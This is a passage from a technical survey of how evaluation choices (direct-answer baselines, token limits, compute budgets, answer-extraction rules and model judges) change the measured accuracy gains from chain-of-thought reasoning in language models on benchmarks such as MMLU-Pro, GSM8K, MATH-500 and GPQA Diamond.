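Choosing models with the wrong baseline can reduce accuracy. Ariel and colleagues imagined a team that can use chain of thought on only a third of its models and wants to pick those that gain most. If the team uses requested answers in practice but picks models by their gains over forced answers, it gives up an extra 8.8 points of accuracy per chosen model on GSM8K and 13.1 on MATH-500. If it makes the opposite mistake, it gives up between 2.4 and 3.0 points on the three main benchmarks.

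A team that does not know which kind of direct answer it will use can request direct answers on half of its trial questions and force them on the other half. On all four benchmarks, this split limited the worst-case loss better than using one baseline for every question. To interpret a published gain, readers need only two more pieces of information, the model's w and how the evaluator obtained the direct answer.

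### When a model cannot stop reasoning

Both baselines assume that an evaluator can switch off a model's reasoning mode. According to Ariel and colleagues, this is no longer possible for the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The option to turn thinking off remains mainly in smaller or older models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists it for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 accepts a request to disable thinking, and Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 accept it except at their two highest effort levels. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 reject it. Sonnet 5.5 also rejects it but has a separate setting that skips thinking before the reply. Google Cloud's documentation states that users cannot turn thinking off for Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

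When asked for only the answer, these models give a short reply but may first produce thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning. A w counted from the visible text would be close to zero even if the model reasoned on every question, so the evaluator has to count the billed reasoning tokens instead. Anthropic charges for all reasoning tokens, including those it does not show. Ariel and colleagues confirmed that the bill for Qwen4-Max included no reasoning tokens.

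Forcing an answer does not work for every model either, because the developer's interface must let the evaluator write the start of the reply. Alibaba's interface allows this for Qwen4-Max. Lei and colleagues could not confirm that it was possible for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash and left both models out of that experiment.

When a model does not offer "none" as a reasoning setting, an evaluator can only compare two levels of reasoning. OpenAI tells developers to use "low" for such models. The difference between "low" and "high" shows what extra reasoning adds, which may be far less than what reasoning adds over a direct answer. Anthropic's models decide for each request whether to think and for how long, so at a low setting they may answer some questions directly and reason about others. The evaluator can tell these replies apart by recording the reasoning tokens for each question.

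## GPQA Diamond: what longer answers cost in time and tokens

Written reasoning takes time to generate and costs money. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School compared the time it takes with the gain in accuracy on GPQA Diamond. The benchmark consists of the 198 hardest questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs get 65% right and skilled non-experts with web access get 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

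In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested five models without a reasoning mode (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and three with one (o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The direct prompt told the model to answer without any explanation or thinking, and the chain-of-thought prompt was "Think step by step." A default prompt gave no instruction and omitted the answer format that the other prompts required. The researchers asked every question 25 times under each prompt, for 4,950 answers per model and prompt.

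Chain-of-thought prompting raised the average accuracy of the models without a reasoning mode. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 13.5 points over the direct prompt and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 11.7. GPT-4o-mini gained the least, 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues write these changes as percentages, but they appear to be percentage points. Most models also wrote a short chain of thought under the default prompt. Some of the direct answers may contain reasoning too, but probably few, since Lei and colleagues found reasoning in only 5.4% of multiple-choice replies under a similarly strict prompt.

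### Average accuracy and consistency

To measure consistency, Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model answered correctly in all 25 runs. On this measure, the gains mostly disappeared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1 points, and GPT-4o did not change significantly. The other three models got significantly worse, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the largest gain in average accuracy, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which lost 17.2 points.

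Both results can hold at once. Suppose a model answers one hard question correctly in 5 of 25 runs and two easy questions correctly in all 25. With reasoning, it answers the hard question correctly in 15 runs and each easy one in 24. It gains 8 correct answers overall, but the number of questions it always gets right falls from two to none. Meincke and colleagues think something like this happened, with reasoning helping on difficult questions and adding occasional errors on easy ones, a pattern that an evaluator cannot detect by running each question once.

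Asking the reasoning models for steps did little to improve their accuracy. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A 3-point change is about six of the 198 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became less consistent, as the share of questions it always got right fell by 13.1 points.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the models without a reasoning mode 35% to 600% slower, adding 5 to 15 seconds per question. It made the reasoning models 20% to 80% slower, adding 10 to 20 seconds. Ten extra seconds on each of 4,950 answers adds almost 14 hours if the evaluator runs them one after another. Most evaluators send many questions at once, so the extra tokens matter more to them than the delay, which matters more to a person waiting for a reply.

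These models are now old. GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' ranking on GPQA Diamond with 96.3%.

### A bill for MMLU-Pro

The output cost of an evaluation is the number of questions times the tokens per answer times the price per token. The table shows this cost for the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro at an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens and at $0.27, DeepSeek's price for V4 Flash in August 2026 according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

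| Tokens per answer | Total output | Cost at $10 per million | Cost at $0.27 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (direct answer) | 0.12 million | $1.20 | $0.03 |
| 400 (short chain of thought) | 4.8 million | $48.13 | $1.30 |
| 8,000 (long reasoning) | 96.3 million | $962.56 | $25.99 |

The prompts add to the cost of the answers. A prompt with five worked examples might run to 1,000 tokens, and 12,032 such prompts would cost $1.68 at V4 Flash's input price of $0.14 per million tokens. That total is more than the 400-token answers cost on the same model.

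At $10 per million tokens, each additional token per answer adds about 12 cents to the bill, so an evaluator can convert any published token count into a cost. The next table does this for average token counts on MMLU, from *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), and on mathematics problems, from *OckBench* (2025), which measures how efficiently models reason.

| Model | Questions | Tokens per answer | MMLU-Pro bill at that length |
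|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | MMLU | 440 | $53 |
| Llama 8B | MMLU | 689 | $83 |
| QwQ 32B, a reasoning model | MMLU | 1,120 | $135 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mathematics | 4,100 | $493 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | Mathematics | 6,700 | $806 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, maximum effort | Mathematics | 87,900 | $10,576 |

The 400 tokens in the illustration are therefore about right for an ordinary chain of thought on exam questions. The 8,000 tokens are realistic for a reasoning model on mathematics, but probably too many for MMLU-Pro, much of which is recall. The cost in the last row is higher than anyone would pay, because of the subject matter and because DeepSeek's prices are low.

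Actual bills from 2025 differ by similar amounts. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports what Artificial Analysis spent running its seven benchmarks. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 produced 44 million tokens and cost $2,767, while GPT-4o produced 5.5 million and cost $109. The output was eight times as long and the bill 25 times as high, so o1's higher price per token accounts for roughly the remaining factor of three. In total, Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 on 12 reasoning models and $2,400 on more than 80 non-reasoning models.

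*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops by a factor of five to ten each year. Longer outputs offset part of that saving, and many evaluators cut costs by running only a sample of the questions.

### What a token limit removes

Evaluators also save time and tokens by limiting the length of each output, but the limit affects some questions more than others. All 15 models in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* wrote more on the MMLU questions they got wrong than on those they got right. QwQ 32B averaged 1,538 tokens on the questions it got wrong and 1,050 on those it got right.

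Yue, Madaan and colleagues (2024), in *HARP*, measured how the length of chains of thought varies with difficulty, using problems from US mathematics competitions that they sorted into six levels. All ten models they tested wrote longer chains of thought on harder problems, including models that developers had presumably not trained to reason at length. Solutions written by people also get longer with difficulty, and Yue and colleagues suggest that models may have learned this pattern from such texts.

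A token limit that most outputs never reach can therefore remove many of the answers to the hardest questions. Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy questions that take 1,000 tokens each and 20 hard ones that take 6,000. Without a limit, the run produces 200,000 tokens. A limit of 4,096 reduces that by only 19%, to about 162,000, because the model still writes 4,096 tokens on each hard question, yet it cuts off every hard question before the answer. Direct answers never reach the limit, so the measured CoT gain shrinks on the questions where reasoning might have helped most.

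Yue and colleagues chose each model's token limit by running the model on 100 random problems and picking a value that fewer than ten outputs reached. Only 197 of the 4,780 problems they scored are in the hardest level, so a random 100 would contain about four of them, and a limit that cut off all four could still meet this criterion. They gave the o1 models 8,192 tokens and acknowledged that this might understate the models' scores on hard problems, but a second run with more tokens would have cost too much.

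A tight token limit can badly distort a ranking. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested models on the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Kimi, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, scored 0% and averaged exactly 2,048 tokens per answer. An average that is exactly a power of two almost certainly means that every output hit a limit. Qwen-0.6B, less than a thousandth of Kimi's size, scored 16.7% under a limit of 8,192 tokens.

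Zeng and colleagues describe their comparison with the large commercial models as matched in reasoning length. But a model that averages 2,000 tokens under a high limit can use 8,000 on a hard problem and 500 on an easy one, which a model limited to 2,048 tokens can't do.

Answers do not keep getting longer as problems become extremely hard. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), failed attempts got shorter as the problems got harder, probably because the models abandoned each approach sooner. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 101,700 tokens at the easiest level to 73,900 at the hardest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 31,300 to 19,900. A token limit would do less harm on the hardest problems, since the models were not about to find the answer.

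### How evaluators set the limit

Published token limits for the same kind of question differ widely. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues allowed most models 128 tokens for a chain of thought. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which covers small models for phones and laptops, gives limits of 8,192 tokens for MMLU-Pro and 4,096 for GSM8K and MATH. For MMLU and GPQA Diamond, Liquid AI scored option probabilities instead. Artificial Analysis now allows 16,384 tokens for models without reasoning and the developer's maximum for reasoning models, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

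A high token limit adds little to the bill if the model stops by itself, because developers charge only for the tokens it generates. The exceptions are outputs that don't end on their own. Yue and colleagues looked at outputs that had reached the limit and found models repeating the same passage or working through an infinite list of cases. If 5% of MMLU-Pro outputs did this, they would add about $99 to the bill with a limit of 16,384 tokens, at $10 per million tokens, and about $25 with a limit of 4,096.

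Evaluators should publish the output limit and the share of outputs that reached it. The share matters because many evaluators give unfinished outputs no credit. On GPQA Diamond, for instance, Epoch AI gives no points to an output that lacks the required answer line, so a model can score worse than random guessing.

### Scores as a function of budget

A score measured under a single limit may depend as much on the limit as on the model. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how scores change as the budget grows in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, bringing the total to 12 models.

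Their budgets count everything a model reads and writes while it works on a task, often over many turns with tools, so they are far larger than an output limit for one answer. When the text grew too long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. Models could submit an answer up to 999 times. In half of the runs, they received feedback on whether each submission was correct.

The table compares a typical published budget with the largest one the team tried. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, so that the rows can be compared.

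| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | 9 |
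| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | 0.1 |

Larger budgets clearly helped on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam but barely helped on HealthBench, even with 625 times as many tokens. TerminalBench looks flat only because its typical budget was already close to the maximum, where all six models were still improving.

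The cybersecurity scores also kept rising. On 71 challenges in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden string, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million.

The gains on FrontierMath are uncertain, because the team used only 12 problems and the gain varied between models by about as much as its average. Some of the improvement also comes from repeated attempts, since McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solved if any submission is correct, even when the model later replaces it with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they were not. The second figure is closer to what an ordinary user would see, though still too high.

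Newer models made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off at smaller budgets than the newer models' scores did. An evaluator who tests every generation at the same small budget would miss part of the progress. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as a function of budget, stating the protocol, and comparing models over the same range of budgets.

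For a plain chain-of-thought run, this curve needs no extra output. The evaluator runs the benchmark once with a generous limit and records the length Tᵢ of each output. If cᵢ is 1 when answer i is correct and 0 otherwise, the score at any lower limit L is

S(L) = (1/N) × (the sum of cᵢ over all outputs with Tᵢ ≤ L)

where N is the number of questions. This works because a model that does not know the limit writes the same text up to the point where the limit cuts it off. It gives unfinished outputs no credit. A reader can then see whether the score was still rising at the limit, and can read off the score for a budget of their own.

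### How much of the length is needed

Some problems do require long reasoning. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on tasks of adjustable size, such as finding the majority value in a list. With reasoning off or at its minimum, accuracy fell to chance as the lists grew. With reasoning on, accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew in proportion to problem size, as the paper's theory predicts. On easier tasks, such as finding a maximum, the model did well without reasoning and did not write more for larger problems.

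Other reasoning is excessive. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* tested 53 models on 14 elementary tasks, including adding, sorting and finding a median. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 78.9% with an average of 379 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to write long chains of thought, scored 72.2% with an average of 6,066 tokens. On one division problem that both models answered correctly, Phi-4 used 47 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning used 1,456 because it checked the result three times.

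Capping outputs at 1,024 tokens lowered Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy from 72.2% to 53.5% and Phi-4-reasoning-plus's from 69.5% to 44.3%. Asking for brevity worked a little better, reducing Phi-4-reasoning's output by 63%, but it also lowered accuracy.

The same data don't support the broader claim that training models to reason at length hurts them on simple arithmetic. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B scored 86.5% with 3,608 tokens, while its predecessor Qwen2.5-14B scored 63.7% with 260. Phi-4-mini also improved with reasoning training, from 54.6% to 70.2%. Additional effort does look wasteful for models that already do well. OpenAI's o3 scored 97% at low, medium and high effort, though it had almost no room to improve.

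Training can also make the reasoning shorter. Zeng and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and penalised low-confidence stretches of text in outputs that ran too long. On four sets of competition mathematics, this cut Qwen-8B's average output by 76%, from 6,252 to 1,476 tokens, while accuracy stayed at about 62%. The comparison probably favours the method, because the original model averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME under a limit of 8,192, so the limit must have cut off many of its answers.

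In November 2026, Mehrafarin and Konstas reported in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* that direct prompts produced more accurate answers than chains of thought, with about a tenth of the tokens. They tested two small open models on 25 tasks (GSM8K, StrategyQA and 23 parts of BIG-Bench Hard).

| Protocol | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: tokens | Qwen 2.5 7B: accuracy | Qwen 2.5 7B: tokens |
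|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
| Direct prompt, steered | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |

Mehrafarin and Konstas change the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes at each token. For each question, they had the model write a chain of thought and saved the hidden state at every token. They then inserted each saved state into the direct prompt and checked whether the model now answered correctly. They averaged the states that led to the right answer, subtracted half the average of the others, and turned the direct prompt's final state to point in the resulting direction. On GSM8K, the steered Llama still wrote out its calculations, but in 39 tokens instead of 179.

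This shows that the models can reach the right answer in far fewer words than they normally use. The method does not save evaluators compute, because the researchers needed the correct answer to sort the states, and they needed the full chain of thought and a test run for each of its tokens before steering. On yes-or-no questions, a state that produces the right answer may also encode little more than that answer.

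Two further tests suggest that knowing each answer was essential. When the researchers averaged the directions over all questions in a task and applied the average to those same questions, accuracy was 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen, no better than with an ordinary direct prompt. They also trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, which brought no improvement.

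## Reading the final answer: the same outputs under five extraction rules

Long chains of thought take more compute to generate, and the answer is harder to find in them. Jo and colleagues measured how much a score depends on the extraction rule. They ran five open reasoning models on MMLU with a limit of 4,096 tokens per output. Three are Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other two, R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen3-8B, are smaller models that DeepSeek trained to reason like R1.

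They compared five rules, each of which takes the last match it finds:

1. *Strict-match* looks for a few fixed phrases, such as "The answer is", and takes what follows.
2. *Flexible-extract* takes an option letter in parentheses, such as (B).
3. *Instructed-format* adds a sentence to the prompt that asks for an answer field with only the letter in it, then looks for that field.
4. *Answer-is-correct* covers many more phrases than strict-match, including "X is the correct answer".
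5. *Last-extract* takes a capital letter from A to D that stands on its own.

Only the third rule requires a change to the prompt, which may also change the reasoning. If a rule finds no answer, the output counts as wrong.

In one output from Qwen3-32B, only flexible-extract identified the model's final answer. The output ended with "the correct answer is:" followed by a typeset box containing the text of the option instead of its letter. Strict-match found nothing. The typesetting commands kept answer-is-correct from matching the last sentence, so it returned a letter from the middle of the model's thinking. Instructed-format found the box, but the option text inside it did not match the stored letter. Last-extract returned a C that was the symbol for a unit of measurement.

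Across all of MMLU, the choice of rule changed the order of the three Qwen3 models.

| Extraction method | Order of the Qwen3 models, best first |
|---|---|
| Strict-match | 8B, 32B, 14B |
| Flexible-extract | 8B, 14B, 32B |
| Answer-is-correct | 14B, 32B, 8B |
| Second call (discussed below) | 32B, 14B, 8B |

Jo and colleagues also write that R1-Llama-8B ranked above R1-Qwen3-8B under answer-is-correct, but their scores contradict this. R1-Qwen3-8B scored 77.6% under that rule, its best result, while R1-Llama-8B scored no higher than 64.8% under any rule.

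The differences are larger on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K. For GSM8K, Jo and colleagues adapted some rules to extract numbers and dropped last-extract, which looks for letters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Extraction method | MMLU-Pro: Qwen3-32B | MMLU-Pro: R1-Qwen3-8B | GSM8K: Qwen3-32B | GSM8K: R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict-match | 15.3 | 10.9 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| Flexible-extract | 47.2 | 41.3 | 33.3 | 85.1 |
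| Instructed-format | 52.6 | 49.7 | 93.5 | 85.8 |
| Answer-is-correct | 68.4 | 53.5 | 89.6 | 83.4 |
| Last-extract | 66.8 | 45.3 | – | – |
| Second call | 77.0 | 66.4 | 95.0 | 91.1 |

With flexible-extract, the 8-billion-parameter model beats the 32-billion one on GSM8K by 52 points. With the second call, it trails by 4.

### Asking the model again

As a remedy, Jo and colleagues propose a second call that adds the cue "Answer:" after the finished reasoning and compares the probabilities of the options. They turn the model's reasoning mode off for this call. On questions without options, the model writes a short answer that a simple rule can extract.

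The table compares MMLU scores in percent. The first column shows scores from option probabilities with no reasoning, and the second shows those from whichever of the five extraction rules worked best for each model.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning, best rule | Reasoning, second call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78.4 | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.7 | 83.8 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2 | 82.1 | 83.3 |
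| R1-Llama-8B | 53.0 | 64.8 | 68.8 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 66.2 | 77.6 | 80.7 |

Qwen3-32B gains 3.7 points from reasoning with the best rule and 8.7 with the second call, so scoring with the rule misses more than half of the gain.

A higher score does not prove that the second call extracts the answer correctly, since the model could be solving the question again. Jo and colleagues therefore took 300 outputs on which the two methods disagreed and labelled by hand the answer that the reasoning had reached, whether or not it was right. The second call matched these labels far more often than the rules did. In a similar check on GSM8K, the second call was right in 16.3% of the disagreements and the rule in 6.1%. Both were wrong in more than three quarters of them, so most disagreements were on questions that the model had failed anyway.

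Jo and colleagues also had other models make the second call. When Gemma-3-1B, a very small model, read Qwen3-32B's outputs, the score was 86.9%, almost the same as when Qwen3-32B read its own. Gemma-3-1B could hardly reach that score by itself, so it must mostly have been extracting answers from the outputs. But the model making the second call can also add knowledge. R1-Llama-8B's outputs scored 68.8% when it read them itself and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B did. Jo and colleagues recommend using the model under test for both calls.

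Unfinished outputs are harder to interpret. Depending on the model, 2.8% to 6.8% of outputs reached the token limit before the thinking ended, mostly because the model was repeating itself. Answer-is-correct found no answer in 31% to 55% of these. The two rules that look only for letters nearly always found one, but it was usually wrong. For example, 29% of the letters flexible-extract took from R1-Llama-8B's unfinished outputs were correct, barely better than guessing among four options.

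The second call also did better on these outputs, even when the model had not yet settled on an answer. In those cases it measures what the model would answer after partial reasoning, which is a different protocol. Unfinished outputs can explain at most 1.8 of the 5 points Qwen3-32B gained, because it had so few of them. They could in principle explain all of R1-Llama-8B's improvement.

The method adds cost, and its two answers occasionally contradict each other. If the model would naturally write its letter in bold, the probability of the plain letter may not reflect its choice. The method also needs the text of the reasoning. When developers hide it, as some do for their reasoning models, the evaluator can feed back only the visible reply.

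### Two patterns and a random option

Wang and colleagues wrote a simpler program for MMLU-Pro. It looks for "answer is", then "Answer:", and picks a random option if neither matches.

Small formatting details can make both patterns fail. In "The answer is **B**", the asterisks for bold text come between the phrase and the letter, so the program guesses. The first pattern, at least as Wang and colleagues print it, also does not require the letter to stand alone, so a reply of "The answer is Gravity" would count as option G.

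A random option is right about 11% of the time, so if the program can't find an answer in 10% of a model's outputs, guessing adds about 1.1 points compared with marking them wrong. Over 1,200 guesses, luck typically moves the score by only about 0.1 points. The larger problem is that guessing hides the failures. If the program found no answers at all, the run would still score about 11%, which looks like the result of a very weak model.

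Rules like these also depend on the prompt they were written for. Artificial Analysis reports 79.8% for Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro. When Jo and colleagues used its extraction rules in their own runs, with a different prompt, they got 63.0%.

### How often a rule finds nothing

Sprague and colleagues revised their prompts to reduce unparseable outputs, then published the share that remained for every model and dataset. These are averages over their 14 models, prompted without worked examples.

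| Benchmark | Unparseable direct answers | Unparseable chains of thought |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| GPQA | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| MATH | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| GSM8K | 2.1% | 1.2% |

Answer extraction fails more often on chains of thought than on direct answers for four of the five benchmarks, but the average failure rates are low. Some models have much higher rates, and not always with chain of thought. On MMLU-Pro, extraction failed on 13.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's chains of thought and 1.0% of its direct answers. For Qwen 2 72B, it failed on 2.0% of chains of thought and 12.2% of direct answers.

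The reported gains were 6.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.5 for Qwen 2 72B. Assuming the reported scores counted unparseable outputs as wrong, excluding those outputs changes the gains to 13.2 and 13.6. Excluding them is probably too generous, as it is with truncated outputs, but extraction could account for almost all of the apparent difference between the two models' gains.

Llama 3.1 70B is a clearer example. With chain-of-thought prompting, it scored 85.6% on GSM8K without worked examples and 96.1% with them, while the share of its outputs that could not be parsed fell from 10.5% to 0.1%. The examples seem to have taught the model how to present its answer, since it could evidently already do the arithmetic.

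Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, ran 36 open models on 15 benchmarks with a limit of 2,048 tokens. They let the models reason but asked them to end with "Final answer:" and the answer. The table gives, for five of the models, the percentage of outputs from which their rule could extract no answer.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
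| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.1 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Apertus 70B | 2.6 | 12.3 | 21.2 | 0.4 | 15.5 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 1.6 | 17.4 | 51.1 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.9 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 25.4 | 92.1 |

The failures generally increase with the difficulty of the questions. Truncation probably explains part of this, because models write more on hard questions.

To measure how much parsing failures lowered scores, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had a large Nvidia model, Nemotron-Super, judge whether each output was correct. For Apertus 70B on GPQA, the rule failed to extract an answer from 21.2% of the outputs, but counting these as wrong lowered the score by only 1.3 points, so few of them contained a correct answer. For Llama 3 70B on MATH, the rule failed on 92.1% of the outputs, and counting these as wrong lowered the score by 71.5 points, because most of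 them were correct but lacked the required ending.

An answer can also be misread when extraction succeeds. The rule extracted something from 99.9% of Qwen3-32B's MMLU outputs, yet the resulting score was 27.9 points below the judge's. The rule requires everything after "Final answer:" to match the stored letter exactly, so the model probably wrote other text along with the letter. Across the multiple-choice benchmarks, this kind of error lowered Qwen3-32B's rank among 36 models by an average of almost 18 places.

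### Equivalent answers in mathematics

A program can compare option letters as text, but the same number can be written correctly in many ways. One half may appear as 1/2, 0.5, 2/4 or a typeset fraction, and a length may appear with or without its unit. Answers in MATH also include square roots and algebraic expressions, which have many equivalent forms.

Ariel and colleagues avoided most of this by using only the 398 of the 500 questions in MATH-500 whose answer is a single whole number, decimal or fraction. Their strict scoring works as follows:

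1. It takes the contents of the last complete box in the reply.
2. It removes typesetting marks, a final unit, and signs such as those for degrees, dollars and percent.
3. If the rest is not a whole number, a decimal or a simple fraction, the reply has no answer.
4. It converts the number to a fraction in lowest terms and requires an exact match with the reference.

With these steps, 14/4 and 3.5 both become 7/2 and match. An answer of 0.33 does not match 1/3, because there is no tolerance for rounding. Removing the percent sign turns 50% into 50, which is correct if the reference is 50 and wrong if it is 1/2. An unfinished calculation like "10 × 3/2" counts as no answer.

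For some models, the box requirement causes the most extraction failures. When Qwen3.5-122B had to give only its final answer on MATH-500, strict scoring failed to extract an answer from 84.6% of its replies. Nearly all of these replies were bare answers without a box, typically three tokens long.

### Symbolic checkers and model judges

A symbolic checker can handle expressions as well as numbers. It parses the reference and the model's answer as algebraic expressions and tests whether they are equal, for example by simplifying their difference. If the reference is x² + x and the model writes x(x + 1), the difference simplifies to zero and the answer counts as correct. The checker fails when it cannot parse the text the extraction rule passes to it.

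A model judge instead reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply is correct. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared the verdicts of several grading methods with those of the model Nemotron-Super. Their rule-based method uses exact matching for multiple-choice questions and Math-Verify, Hugging Face's symbolic checker, for mathematics. The table gives the percentage of each method's verdicts that differed from Nemotron-Super's.

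| Method | MMLU | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction rule, then exact match or Math-Verify | 11.9 | 32.0 | 5.6 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-14B as judge | 1.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B as judge | 49.8 | 34.1 | 28.8 | 41.3 |
| JudgeLM 33B, a model trained as a judge | 33.4 | 26.5 | 55.7 | 54.5 |
| BERT-as-a-Judge | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.2 | 6.3 |

BERT-as-a-Judge is a classifier with only 210 million parameters, which the team trained on about a million of Nemotron-Super's verdicts.

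The 26.7% on MATH includes outputs from which the rule extracted nothing, but many models lost more to failed matches between the extracted answer and the reference. Gemma 3 27B lost 2 points on MATH to missing answers and 27 to failed matches, while on GSM8K it lost 0.8 points in total. That many failed matches may have as much to do with how the extracted text was passed to Math-Verify as with the algebra.

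The best judges' reported error rates are probably too low. On MMLU, human raters disagreed with Nemotron-Super on 3.6% of a sample, so Qwen3-14B's 1.4% error rate means only that it agrees closely with that model. In mathematics, human raters disagreed with Nemotron-Super on about 1% of GSM8K answers and 1.4% of MATH answers.

A judge can also reject most of the correct answers. Jo and colleagues tested judges on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options. For the same Qwen3-32B outputs, measured accuracy was 3.1% with Qwen3-32B as the judge, 49.5% with Qwen3-14B and 93.9% with R1-Llama-8B. In a sample of 100 outputs, the Qwen3-32B judge accepted 8 answers and human raters accepted 51. Since the smaller Qwen3-14B gave plausible scores, the cause may be the judging prompt or how the evaluators read the judge's reply. A judge therefore needs testing on hand-labelled answers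 before use.

### Strict and lenient scoring

Ariel and colleagues scored every output twice. Strict scoring accepted a correct answer only in the required format, and lenient scoring, which they call content scoring, also accepted it elsewhere in the reply.

To check the lenient scores, three of the authors read outputs without knowing how either method had scored them. The sample included 215 GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard outputs that lenient scoring had credited and strict scoring had rejected, and the raters judged 98.1% of these correct. One rater was less reliable than the others, accepting 12 of 27 outputs that both methods had marked wrong, while the other two accepted only 1 of 49 between them. For outputs that two raters had read, the 98.1% relies mostly on the stricter two raters' verdicts, and including the third rater's would lower it to 95.3%. The check did not cover MATH-500.

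Strict scoring can exaggerate the gain from chain of thought. On HotpotQA, Qwen3.5-122B scored 18.8% under strict scoring when asked for an answer without reasoning and 61.6% with chain of thought, a gain of 42.8 points. Under lenient scoring, the two scores were 61.3% and 64.2%, a gain of 2.9 points. Without reasoning, the model was nearly as accurate but often left out the box that strict scoring requires.

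The bias can also understate the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. On BIG-Bench Hard, the median gain over requested answers in the main panel was 11.8 points under strict scoring and 20.5 under lenient scoring. The strict figure was lower because strict scoring missed many correct answers at the end of chains of thought.

### Do format demands lower accuracy?

Evaluators can reduce these failures by requiring a fixed format, but this might make the model reason worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues found that models did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in a structured format such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally did more damage. In some runs, the model filled in the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered directly instead of reasoning first. The company .txt, which sells structured-output software, replied that the free-form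 and structured runs had used different prompts, and that structured output did at least as well when the prompts matched.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues later compared three instructions across their models. The strict one allowed only the words "Final answer:" followed by the answer. The soft one let the model write anything before ending with that line. The third did not specify a format. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

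| Benchmark | Strict | Soft | No format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.1 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| MATH | 49.3 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
| MMLU | 59.4 | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 38.0 | 44.3 | 42.6 |
| GPQA | 32.3 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| HotpotQA | 66.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 |
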